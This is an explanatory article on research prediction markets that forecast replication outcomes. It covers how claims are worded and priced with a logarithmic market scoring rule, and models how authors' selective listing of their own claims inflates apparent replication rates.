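# How authors choose which claims to list on research prediction markets, and how to limit the bias

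## How research prediction markets work and how claims get onto them

On a research prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to whether a scientific claim passes a later test. The test is usually a replication, in which a team asks the same question again with data that the original study did not use. The traders, most of them researchers, trade before the result is out, and the price serves as a forecast. Replications are slow and expensive, so a cheaper forecast is useful, and their results are rarely certain in advance. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed large replication projects, in which between 36% and 62% of findings held up.

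Funders and editors who look at such a market usually want to know how far they can trust a whole journal, method or field, not only the particular claims listed. Whether they can learn this from the market depends a good deal on how the claims got onto it.

### One claim from wording to payout

A claim is one testable finding taken from a study, worded so that a later test can count for or against it. Suppose a psychology paper reports that people who write down a savings goal save more over the next month. "Written goals help people save" is too loose to bet on. A usable wording names the experiment and the comparison, and says what counts as success. In most of these markets, the replication must find an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. Dreber, Pfeiffer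 and colleagues (2015) ran the markets described in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. One of them summarised each hypothesis, and the team carrying out the replication commented on the summary and approved it.

The organiser then lists the claim, which means putting it on the market for people to bet on. Traders get the original paper and the replication plan. One contract pays, say, $1 if the claim replicates and nothing if it fails, and a second contract does the reverse. One of the two always pays, so a bank can sell the pair for $1 without risk, as Hanson (1990) pointed out in *Could Gambling Save Science*.

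If the savings claim replicates, each contract pays its holder 1, whatever the holder paid for it. When the contract trades at 0.60, a trader who puts the chance of replication at 0.75 expects to make 0.15 on each one bought. A trader who puts the chance at 0.45 values the opposite contract at 0.55 and can buy it for 0.40, so also expects to make 0.15. Buying the contract pushes its price up and buying the opposite contract pushes it down, until few traders expect a worthwhile gain. Dreber and colleagues kept trading open for two weeks, gave each participant $100 to trade with, and barred people from betting on replications they were working on. Resolution, the settling of the bets, came about five months after trading closed.

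### Reading the price as a probability

A contract priced at 0.60 is a fair bet for someone who thinks the claim has a 60% chance, which is the simple reason for reading the price as a probability. But traders disagree, and *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) shows how little the price might reveal about their beliefs. In its model, each trader stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. Each pair of contracts costs 1, with one side paying 0.60 and the other 0.40, so 60% of the money is on the first side. The model assumes budgets are unrelated to beliefs, so 60% of the traders are on that side too. The price therefore reveals only that 60% of traders think the chance is above 0.60. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 0.36, if those traders are just above 0.60 and the rest are near zero, to about 0.84, if those traders are nearly certain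 and the rest are just below 0.60.

That is a wide range, but only rather odd collections of beliefs reach either end. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied with conditions under which the price matches the average belief, and showed that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. How close depends mainly on how risk-averse traders are and how much their beliefs differ. This is mostly reassuring for someone running a market, though only outcomes can show whether the traders' beliefs are accurate.

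### Quoting prices when traders are few

A market on a single finding attracts few traders. Between 18 and 40 people traded on each claim in the markets of Dreber and colleagues, and with so few traders, a buyer may wait a long time for a seller. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a worse case, in which one person has information and everyone else knows they lack it. Nobody will trade with that person, so the price never reflects the information.

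The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and to sell and moves its quote after every trade. Replication markets have mostly used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If s is the number of contracts the program has sold so far, net of those it has bought back, it quotes

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

where the organiser chooses b. With nothing sold the price is 0.50. The larger b is, the more contracts it takes to shift the price.

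Dreber and colleagues set b at 100, with contracts that paid $1. A price of 0.60 then means the program has sold about 41 contracts. Our trader, who thinks the probability is 0.75, could raise the price to that level by buying another 69 contracts at steadily rising prices, for $47 in total. If 0.75 is right, those contracts are worth $52 on average, an expected gain of about $5, but the trader would lose the whole $47 if the replication failed. Someone who put an entire $100 account into one claim could move its price from 0.50 to 0.82.

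The program can lose money, and somebody has to cover the loss. The logarithmic rule caps that loss however many people trade. For a claim that opens at 0.50 with b at 100, the cap is about $69. Hanson treats the loss as a fee that a patron pays for information, since the money goes to the people who move the price towards the eventual outcome.

### From Hanson's proposal to markets on replications

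In a 1990 paper, Hanson proposed a betting market on disputed scientific questions, called "idea futures", which was far more ambitious than a tool for forecasting replications. Hanson argued that academic life rewards people for being popular with insiders when it should reward them for being right, and offered the market as a remedy. It would have no central management. In Hanson's words, "Anyone could author a claim on any subject of interest to them", and they could then engage a judging organisation to give a verdict later. Where stakes were small, a lottery would decide whether the claim was judged at all.

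Hanson's leading example is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Wegener could have opened a market on the theory, for geologists to judge a century later, and offered to bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance that it would be vindicated. Opponents would have had to accept that figure or spend money to lower it. The example is meant to show that outsiders can make their field consider a theory by listing it themselves.

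The first markets on replications came more than two decades later and were quite different. Dreber and colleagues based theirs on the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large effort to repeat findings from three leading journals. They ran 23 markets in November 2012 and 21 in October 2014, each time with just under 50 active traders. Replicators finished 41 of the 44 studies, and 16 of those (39%) replicated. The average market price across all 44 was 0.55. If a price above 0.50 counts as a forecast of success, 71% of the markets' forecasts were correct, compared with 58% for a survey of the participants taken before trading.

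Gordon and colleagues pooled these markets with those from three other projects, covering 103 findings in all. Prices predicted 73% of outcomes correctly, but the average price was 0.63, while only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while about a third of those priced higher failed to replicate.

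The most recent study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), covered 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Students and early-career researchers working with a Hong Kong team ran the replications. Market prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, weaker than the 0.58 in the pooled data. With so few findings, the 13-point gap could be chance, but the earlier markets also overestimated how many findings would replicate.

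| Project | How findings got in | Findings | Average price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 2008 issues of three journals, limited to replications due soon | 40 | 0.56 | 38% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | Laboratory experiments in two journals, 2011–2014 | 18 | 0.75 | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | Project team chose for variety | 24 | 0.64 | 46% |
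| Social Science Replication Project | Experiments in *Science* and *Nature*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 0.63 | 62% |
| Hong Kong replications | Coordinator chose, largely for influence | 28 | 0.70 | 57% |

(The first row has 40 findings because the pooled data leave out one that lacked survey forecasts.)

Some of the excess may be due to the replications. Gordon and colleagues note that those in the first two projects had limited statistical power, so a few real effects probably failed to replicate. Still, traders seem to be too optimistic. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, compared market prices for 70 of the pooled findings with forecasts from a simple statistical model that used only the strength of the original results. The model's forecasts closely matched actual replication rates, while the market prices tended to be too high. The model, which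 needs no traders, also did very slightly better on the Brier score (the average squared forecasting error, so lower is better), with 0.216 against the markets' 0.220.

None of the original authors chose the findings in that table, so prices can be well above outcomes even without selective listing (listing some claims and holding back others based on private knowledge about how they will resolve). The same gap on a market where authors do choose the claims is therefore not proof that they chose strategically.

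Newer markets follow the format less strictly. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let trained software agents trade alongside researchers on 30 findings from SCORE, a replication programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The mixed markets did at least as well as markets of agents alone in most fields, though not in marketing or education. In *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, Ahart (2026) reports that the commercial exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi now take bets on matters such as disease outbreaks, and that worries about insider trading are growing. In October 2025, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on the Nobel Peace Prize winner placed hours before the announcement.

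### Three routes onto the market

A claim's author can list it, as Wegener would have done. More recently, *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) proposes that anyone running an experiment should be able to open a market on its result and trade there once they know the answer. They would have to put their profits into a bet on the broader question that the experiment addresses. Klett wants informed researchers to profit because that is how the scheme funds research.

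A third party can list the claims instead. The coordinator of the Hong Kong replications picked papers for their impact on later work, and the median paper had over a thousand citations. This also biases the set, so the 57% isn't a replication rate for ordinary papers in those fields. But readers can see that the coordinator favored famous papers and roughly allow for it, which is much harder when the choice depends on something only the author knows.

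The last route is to draw claims at random from a sampling frame, which is a full list of papers or claims. The economics project in the table came close. It included all 18 experiments of one type that two journals had published over four years, then used a fixed rule to choose a claim from each paper. The rule started with the most central result and ended with a random pick if several results still qualified. Bias can still enter if someone chooses which items in the frame to use. The psychology project had a frame, but Dreber and colleagues opened markets only on replications due to finish within two months, and studies that are quick to repeat may differ from the rest.

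### Choosing what to list and choosing what to resolve

When organisers cannot afford to replicate every claim on a market, there are two selections, which are easy to confuse. The first determines which claims traders can bet on, and the second determines which of those claims are tested. Dreber and colleagues suggested two ways to make the second selection. An organiser could open markets on many studies and replicate a random subset after trading closes, or could use prices to decide which replications to fund, for instance those of the findings that traders trust least.

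Suppose a market lists 200 claims and the organiser has a budget for 20 replications. If the organiser picks the 20 at random, the share that replicates is a fair estimate of the listed rate, which is the share of all 200 that would replicate. If the organiser picks the 20 with the lowest market prices, the share will probably be lower, and it describes only claims that traders already doubted. Neither result covers claims that were never listed. The base rate is the share of all claims in the body of research that would replicate, listed or not, and even a random sample cannot recover it from a list that somebody has already filtered.

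Authors are well placed to filter the claims they list, because they may know how many analyses came before the one in the paper, or that a follow-up in the same laboratory failed. Hanson set aside most worries about insider trading on the grounds that nature has no insiders, but published findings do have them. He also warned traders to be wary when a stranger offers an oddball bet, because the offer itself is information. Suppose an author has ten findings and privately, and correctly, gives four of them an 80% chance of replicating and the other six a 30% chance. The expected replication rate is 50% across all ten, but 80% if the author lists only the four good ones. Even if the organiser replicates every listed claim, the results will make this author's research look far more reliable than it is.

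## Working out which claims an author will list

The author with ten findings listed the four strong ones and left out the six weak ones. Whether a real author would do the same depends on what they gain and lose by listing a claim. This is simple to calculate if the author knows each claim's chance of passing and the organiser tries to replicate every listed claim.

### The listing threshold

Let q be the author's private probability, meaning the chance the author privately gives a claim of passing its test. Suppose that a pass earns the author R, a failure costs L, and listing costs c either way. R might be a funder's bonus, L the embarrassment of a public failure, and c a fee or the hours it takes to write a replication plan. An author who keeps the claim back gains and loses nothing, so listing pays when

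qR − (1 − q)L ≥ c

Solving for q gives the listing threshold, the private probability above which the author gains by listing:

t = (L + c) / (R + L)

With R = L = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. If a field has 1,000 claims whose private probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, authors list the 400 claims above 0.6. These average 0.8, so about 320 of them pass and the listed rate is 80%. The 600 unlisted claims average 0.3, so about 180 of them would have passed. That makes about 500 of the 1,000 claims, a base rate of 50%. Estimating the field's base rate from its market therefore gives a figure 30 percentage points too high, even though nobody lied and every replication was sound.

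Other terms give other thresholds in the same field:

| Gain R | Loss L | Cost c | Threshold t | Claims listed | Listed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 800 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 700 | 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 400 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 200 | 90% |

Making listing free does not remove the bias, because fear of failure is enough to stop authors from listing weak claims. An organiser might introduce harsher penalties for failure to keep authors honest, but these make the list less representative.

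A bet is a simple case because the stakes are R and L. In *Bets As Signals of Article Quality*, Hanson discusses Harry Crane's proposal that authors back their papers with cash at stated odds. An author who offers 19-to-1 odds risks 19 to win 1, so the threshold is 0.95 if the bet brings no other benefit. Readers can then roughly infer the author's threshold from the odds, which they can't do from a bonus or a reputation.

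The closest published model is of drug approval. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) studied a company that privately knows how well its product works and decides whether to pay for a trial. They proved that if a company with a given product pays for a trial, every company with a better product does too, so there is a single cut-off. A rejected company loses only what it spent, which corresponds to L = 0, where the threshold is c/R. The main difference is that the company can raise its chance of passing by running a larger trial, which an author usually cannot do when someone else runs the replication.

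*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If approval is worth $100 million, the threshold for entering is a 10% chance of passing, and a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by entering. If approval is worth $1 billion, the threshold drops to 1% and the same company expects to make $40 million. A regulator would want to keep that company out, but someone estimating a field's base rate would want to include it, because leaving out the hopeless cases makes the estimate too high.

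### When the reward depends on the price

Replications take months, so a journal or a hiring committee may look at the market price instead. The author's gain then depends on what traders believe, and q matters only as far as traders can see or guess it.

Suppose that listing a claim means publishing all the evidence behind it, so that traders price it at q. Economists have studied how companies make a similar choice about which facts to disclose to investors. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the classic result that, if disclosure is free and everyone knows that the company has the facts, investors treat silence as bad news. The companies with the best facts disclose them, and investors then value the rest less. The best of the rest then disclose too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent.

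A cost, c, stops this process early. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) give the stopping condition. The value P that investors put on a silent company must equal the average value of all companies worth less than P + c, because those companies stay silent. In our field of 1,000 claims, claims below P + c average (P + c)/2, so P = c and authors list claims above 2c. With c = 0.2, they list the 600 claims above 0.4. The listed rate is 70%, and readers give an unlisted claim a 20% chance.

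This pressure to list a claim works only if readers notice when it isn't listed. They can see that a published paper has no market, but they don't know about unpublished findings. They may also not know why an author hasn't listed a claim. Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost of disclosure vary between companies in ways outsiders cannot see, so a company's silence might mean bad news or just a high cost. In their data on managers' earnings forecasts, many companies disclosed bad news, which models with one fixed, known cost rule out. Authors' lists probably have no sharp lower cutoff either.

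Habit may also matter. In the model of *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the same cost can support two stable outcomes: many companies disclose and investors judge silence harshly, or fewer disclose and investors are more forgiving. Authors in two fields with identical rules could therefore list different shares of their claims.

The bias can also run downward. Suppose listing reveals none of the author's evidence, so traders price every listed claim at the average for listed claims. An author with a strong claim might prefer to spend 0.2 on an independent replication and take the credit it earns. This resembles George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so owners of good cars refuse to sell at the average price. Bertomeu and colleagues show that their equation also covers this case, with the sellers in place of the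 silent companies. In our field, the price settles at 0.2, authors list the 400 claims below 0.4, and the listed rate is 20%. Few authors can arrange a credible replication for 0.2, so this downward bias is less likely in practice than the upward one.

An author whose reward depends on the price also has a reason to buy contracts to push it up. Hanson expects other traders to anticipate this and push the price back down, which would make a claim look bad if its author did not bet. If he is right, most authors will end up trading on their own claims.

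### When the author profits from trading

An author who can trade doesn't need a bonus to make listing worthwhile. The author doesn't need a less informed trader to bet against either, because the automated market maker takes the other side. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes each trade as replacing the current forecast with a new one, and the trader receives the difference between the two forecasts' scores.

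The size of the gain follows from a formula that Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, derive for the market maker's loss. When an outcome occurs, the market maker loses b times the logarithm of that outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. The traders gain the same amount. An author who moves the price from p to x therefore gains b ln(x/p) if the claim passes and b ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it fails. One of these is always negative. On average the author expects

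b[q ln(x/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))]

The slope of this expression in x is b[q/x − (1 − q)/(1 − x)], which is zero when x = q. The author does best by trading until the price equals q, and then expects to gain

b·KL(q‖p) = b[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. It is zero when q = p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, call the incentive to trade up to one's belief "myopic", meaning that doing so is best for someone who thinks only about the present trade. An author who plans to trade again might trade less now.

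In a market that opens at p = 0.5 with b = 100, an author's expected gain on a claim with q = 0.9 is 100 × (0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about $37. The expected gain is the same for a claim with q = 0.1, where the author buys the contract that pays if the claim fails. It is zero for a claim with q = 0.5. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 takes a stake of $161, but an author with only the $100 that Dreber and colleagues gave each participant would still expect to gain about $34.

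An author who may bet against a claim therefore lists likely failures as well as likely successes. If listing costs about $19, authors in our field list the 200 claims above 0.8 and the 200 below 0.2. The listed rate then equals the base rate of 50%, but only because the field and the opening price are both symmetrical. If weak claims were more common, with the number of claims falling in a straight line to zero at q = 1, the base rate would be 33%. Authors would then list 360 claims below 0.2 and only 40 above 0.8, and the listed rate would be 17%. If the organiser forbids authors to bet against their own claims, the upward bias returns. In the evenly spread field, authors would list only the 200 claims above 0.8, and the listed rate would be 90%.

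Other traders may move the price before the author trades. They can use the p-values of the original findings, which are public and which Gordon and colleagues found were related to whether the findings replicated. The author profits only from knowledge that the price does not yet reflect. With b = 100, a claim with q = 0.9 has an expected profit of about $4 if traders have already priced it at 0.8, while a claim with q = 0.3 that traders have priced at 0.7 has an expected profit of $34. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* gives the general rule that the expected profit from learning a fact is b times the information that the fact carries about the outcome. Profit-seeking authors will thus tend to list claims that look better or worse than they are. Listing such claims is a good way to improve prices, but the selection overstates how often a field's published evidence misleads.

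*Scoring Rules*, an overview of ways to score forecasters, notes that rewarding profit discourages forecasts on long-term questions. An author with limited money has the same reason to prefer claims that will resolve soon.

### Choosing a finding, a wording and a date

If an organiser requires one claim from every paper, the author can still select which one to list. Suppose each paper reports four findings whose private probabilities are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best of the four has an average chance of 4/5, so the listed rate is 80% even though every paper is on the market. With two findings per paper, it would be 67%. The real effect is smaller because findings in one paper usually share a method and a laboratory, so their chances tend to rise and fall together.

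Replication projects also have to choose which claims to test, and that choice limits what their results describe. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) separates the choice of studies from the choice of a result within each study. The psychology project took the last experiment in each article. The economics project favoured each paper's most central result, so its figures hold for the most prominent significant findings in those papers and may not hold for the rest.

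An author can also choose how to word a claim. The savings study's author could list the claim that written goals help people save, or only that they help students at the same university who follow the same instructions for one month. The narrow version is more likely to pass but less useful to know. The definition of success matters even more. If an effect does not exist, a replication has about a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the original direction, but a 50% chance of finding some difference in that direction. Under Crane's proposal, the author's offer specifies what counts as a replication and what counts as success.

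Traders can read the definition and price the claim accordingly, but people who see only a table of results may not read it. Hanson foresaw in 1990 that price lists would carry short summaries and that the fine print might differ from them, but could usually offer buyers only a warning. For claims that are merely badly worded, Hanson suggested that the writers might charge a royalty each time a trader returns a complete set of contracts to the bank for its cash value. Writers would then compete to attract traders with clear, interesting claims, although a popular claim need not be typical.

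Finally, an author chooses when to list. Suppose an author has a claim with q = 0.5 and can run a small follow-up that will move q to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. With R = L = 1 and c = 0.2, listing at once would lose 0.2 on average. Waiting and listing only after good news gains 0.4 half the time, or 0.2 on average. The claim therefore reaches the market only if the follow-up strengthens it, and otherwise nobody hears about it.

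In a story in Hanson's 1990 paper, an imaginary laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and keeps the result secret. A market already exists on whether the mass is above a certain value. Its price implies a 4% chance, but the laboratory now puts the chance at 0.1% at most. The laboratory bets against the high mass, publishes, and sells when the price has fallen to 0.7%, for a gain of $400,000. Hanson treats this as a healthy way to fund research, and it does make the final price more accurate. An author who also controls the listing date can wait to open the market until the result is in.

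Rewards can be designed to withstand some of this. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, worked out which contracts give no expected profit to someone testing an effect that does not exist, no matter when that person stops. In one of their designs, the researcher pays an entry cost and collects a prize when the accumulated evidence first reaches a set level. On their scale, the evidence for a non-existent effect has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a prize of 20 times the entry cost for reaching that level gives no expected profit. Such a contract deters researchers who know their effect does not exist, but it does not make the others list a typical sample of their work.

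### Correct prices on a biased list

Suppose traders in our field price every listed claim at q. Claims priced at 0.70 then pass 70% of the time, claims priced at 0.90 pass 90% of the time, and the average price matches the 80% pass rate of listed claims. The market is excellent by the usual tests, but its average price is 30 percentage points above the field's base rate.

Biased prices are a separate problem from biased listing. If traders were too optimistic and the average price were 0.85, the replications would show that prices were 5 points too high, and the organiser could correct for it. The other 30 points would remain, because they come from 600 claims that have neither a price nor a result. A market can have either bias without the other. For example, prices were too high in the markets that Gordon and colleagues pooled, where authors had no say in the listing.

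The damage grows if someone rewards a high listed rate. A department that raises its authors' threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps just by disapproving of failures, lifts its listed rate from 80% to 90% without improving any research. Forecasting contests have a similar weakness. *Scoring Rules* points out that forecasters' scores are hard to compare when some may have picked easier questions.

Real improvement can even lower the listed rate. Suppose better methods raise the chances of the 200 claims between 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.2 each. The base rate rises from 50% to 54%. But all 200 claims now clear the threshold of 0.6, and they are weaker on average than those already on the market, so the listed rate falls from 80% to 77%. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of drug approval. When the regulator makes the test easier, companies whose products are only slightly better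 than existing ones start to enter. Rejections of effective products can then rise, even though the total share of effective products that fail to reach patients, including those that never entered, does not. A regulator who looks only at the entrants could wrongly conclude that the easier test was harmful.

### What a replication of a listed claim teaches

Authors who list safe claims also steer replications towards results that readers could already predict. One way to measure the waste is in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question that is equally likely to go either way. If the price already shows q, a replication yields on average

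−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit for a claim at 50% and 0.29 bits for a claim at 95%. The cost of the traders' information falls in step: with b = 100, Hanson's 2007 formula has the funder expecting to pay traders at most $69 on a claim that opens at 0.50 and at most $20 on one that opens at 0.95. A replication, however, costs about the same for both.

The loss depends heavily on the threshold. In our field, replicating the 400 claims above 0.6 yields about 262 bits, which is less than a tenth below the roughly 289 bits from 400 claims drawn at random. With a threshold of 0.9, the loss is much larger, since each replication yields only 0.27 bits on average, compared with 0.72 for a random claim. An organiser who cared only about bits would replicate the 400 claims between 0.3 and 0.7, which would yield about 384.

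Bits don't measure how much an answer matters, though. A claim at 95% may deserve a replication more than a claim at 50% if many patients' treatment depends on the first and the second is of no interest to anyone.

### Is selection useful?

A defender of author listing could say that this is a benefit, because authors know their work best and a market that lists their strongest claims helps readers find results worth building on. In our field, a claim picked at random has a 50% chance of replicating. Picking a listed claim raises that to 80% before anyone has traded or run a replication. Much of the work on strategic testing aims for this kind of selection. The contracts of Chugg and colleagues are meant to keep out people who know their effect is not real, and Hossain and colleagues show that a regulator can set a standard at which only companies with effective products find it worthwhile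 to enter.

The argument is sound for that use, provided that authors gain when their claims pass. It does not apply to authors who profit from trading, because listing a claim then shows only that the author expects its price to be wrong. The argument also does not support using the listed rate to measure a field, a journal or a department.

The threshold depends on what the author stands to gain and lose, so even valuable work can fall below it when the private reward is small. Hossain and colleagues make this point about drugs for rare diseases, which may work well but not earn enough to justify a trial. They estimate that for a cancer drug with revenue of around $5 billion, a regulator could relax the usual p-value limit of 0.05 to between 0.1 and 0.2 without attracting ineffective products.

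Bold ideas have a similar difficulty. Hanson hoped that idea futures would help people like Wegener, whose theory looked unlikely at the time. An author who gives such a theory a 20% chance will list it only if R is at least 4L + 5c, so the gain from being right has to be more than four times the loss from being wrong. If R = L, the author would not list it.

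## Estimating how much authors know and how far traders allow for it

The calculations so far assume that authors know each claim's exact chance of passing. Real authors know less, and if they knew nothing, their choices would cause no more bias than picking claims at random. The size of the bias therefore depends on how well authors can tell their strong claims from their weak ones. It also depends on what readers infer from the claims an author leaves out, because an author who expects omissions to raise suspicion has a reason to list weak claims too.

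### From the accuracy of a signal to the listed rate

In a field of 1,000 claims with a base rate of 50%, 500 would pass and 500 would fail. For each claim, the author has a private signal, which might be a memory of how the analysis went or only a hunch. The signal is either good or bad, and it is right with probability a. Authors therefore get good signals for 500a of the claims that would pass and 500(1 − a) of those that would fail, a total of 500. If they list exactly the claims with good signals, the listed rate is 500a/500, or a.

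An author whose signal is no better than a coin toss has a = 0.5, so the listed rate equals the base rate and there is no bias. With a = 0.6 the listed rate is 10 points too high, and with a = 0.9 it is 40 points too high. For a field with some other base rate π, the listed rate is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a))

With a = 0.75, a base rate of 30% produces a listed rate of 56%, while a base rate of 90% produces one of 96%. The same knowledge therefore raises the listed rate much less in a field where nearly everything replicates.

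The evenly spread field in the previous section assumes rather well-informed authors. In that field, someone who knows q and predicts a pass whenever q is above 0.5 would be right 75% of the time. If real authors predict less accurately, the 30-point bias calculated for that field is too high.

Authors with weak signals may also list nothing. A good signal raises an author's private probability only to a, so an author whose signals are right 55% of the time and whose listing threshold is 0.6 never lists a claim. If the threshold is below 1 − a, the author lists everything. Authors may also differ in how they select. Suppose half list only claims with good signals, with a = 0.8, and the other half list everything. Of the 750 claims listed, 450 (60%) would pass, so the bias is 10 points, a third of what it would be if every author selected.

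### What a small private pilot adds

An author who wants a better signal can buy one. Suppose the real effects in a field are all 0.4 standard deviations, the other claims have no effect at all, and the eventual replication is large enough to tell which is which. Before listing a claim, the author privately tests N people, half in each group, and takes a difference above 0.2 standard deviations as good news. The chance that this pilot points the right way is

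a = Φ(d√N / 4)

where d is the size of a real effect and Φ is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below the given value. When effects are smaller, the author uses half the smaller effect as the cut-off.

| People in the pilot | a, if real effects are 0.4 | a, if real effects are 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 59% |
| 40 | 74% | 62% |
| 100 | 84% | 69% |
| 200 | 92% | 76% |

In a field with large effects and cheap participants, a pilot with 40 people is enough to produce a 24-point bias. The pilot also adds to what the author already knew. If an earlier signal that is right 60% of the time was favorable, and the 40-person pilot is too, the author can put the chance of passing at 81%. But an effect half as large requires four times as many people for the same accuracy, and in clinical or field research even a small pilot may cost more than a listing is worth.

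Small pilots can mislead. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculated how much a researcher gains by abandoning studies that begin badly. In one case, dropping a study when its first 25 participants gave a p-value above 0.30 cut the expected number of participants needed for one successful study from about 4,000 to about 3,400. The reduction is small because the rule also stops studies that would have worked.

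Authors' own follow-up studies can also mislead them. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* reports that effects replicated no more successfully in independent studies when the original researchers had published further tests of the same idea. One explanation is that researchers ran those tests as flexibly as the original study. For instance, if they keep checking the data and stop once the result is significant, the false-positive rate can rise from the nominal 5% to between 22% and 29%. But this evidence covers only the follow-ups that authors chose to publish. An author who ran five and published the two that worked also knows about the other three, and has less reason to analyze a pilot selectively when nobody else will see it.

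### Evidence on what authors know

The cleanest way to measure *a* would be to ask authors how likely each of their findings is to replicate, before anyone tries, and then compare their answers with the results. About 80 findings would be enough to estimate *a* to within roughly ten points. Direct evidence is scarce, and most of the relevant studies measured something else.

Prices in existing markets give a rough starting point for estimating how much authors know, because authors can read everything in their own papers that traders can. In the markets that Gordon and colleagues pooled, about two-thirds of the findings priced above 0.50 replicated, compared with 49% of all findings. If authors had known only what traders knew and had listed only those findings, the replication rate among listed findings would have been around 17 points higher than the overall rate. Readers could correct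 for much of this bias because the evidence behind the choice is public, but not for anything the authors knew privately.

This starting point assumes that authors judge their own work as objectively as strangers do. Some surely don't, and their overconfidence reduces the selection bias, because an author who expects every claim to pass will list them all.

The largest measurement of whether authors know things that outsiders miss comes from machine learning and concerns citations. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) surveyed authors at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) just after the submission deadline, before any reviews were in. They asked those with several submissions to rank their papers by quality, so nobody could call all of their own papers excellent. In total, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The researchers then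 counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers they could match reliably.

Papers that their authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked last. Among accepted papers, the averages were 27 and 14. When Su and colleagues compared each author's best-reviewed and worst-reviewed accepted papers, the averages were 26 and 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, and five were ranked last by at least one. The authors evidently knew something that reviewers had missed, and traders are in much the same position as reviewers.

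The advantage looks smaller when converted into a listed rate. The groups differed most in the share of papers with more than 35 citations, which was 16.8% for top-ranked papers and 6.8% for bottom-ranked papers. If the groups are equal in size, top-ranked papers make up 71% of the papers with more than 35 citations and 47% of the rest. In a field where half of claims replicate, a signal equally informative about replication would produce a listed rate of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.47), or 60%.

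This inference could overstate or understate what authors know. Authors can promote a favourite paper, which brings in citations but doesn't help strangers replicate it, though the result did hold after adjustments for self-citation and early posting online. They were also ranking quality and significance, and a surprising result may attract citations whether or not it is true. On the other hand, an author may find it easier to say which analysis was unreliable than which paper will become famous.

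### Doubts that authors keep to themselves

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to name a finding of their own that they no longer believed because of their own mistakes. Seven of the 13 statements received described some form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Christopher Chabris, for example, had reported in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions better when the right side of the brain sees them first. He and a co-author had tried several rules for discarding outliers and chose an unusual one that favoured their hypothesis. They also dropped a weaker experiment from the paper at the journal's request. Readers of the published article could hardly have discovered either fact.

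The project also surveyed 316 researchers anonymously, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Of that group, 52% gave questionable practices such as p-hacking as the main reason. Only 17% of the cases had been made public. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough, 33% worried about hurting co-authors and 24% worried about how others would see it.

This is direct evidence that authors hold unfavourable private information, but it doesn't show that the information is accurate, since nobody tried to replicate the findings they doubted. The respondents were also not a representative sample, as Rohrer and colleagues stress. The 44% is a share of researchers, not of findings. If each respondent had published 20 findings and was equally likely to lose confidence in any of them, about 3% of findings would be doubted. Even if all of these would fail to replicate,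 not listing them would raise a replication rate of 50% only to about 51.5%. Outright loss of confidence is probably too rare to matter much, so a large bias would have to come from milder and more common doubts.

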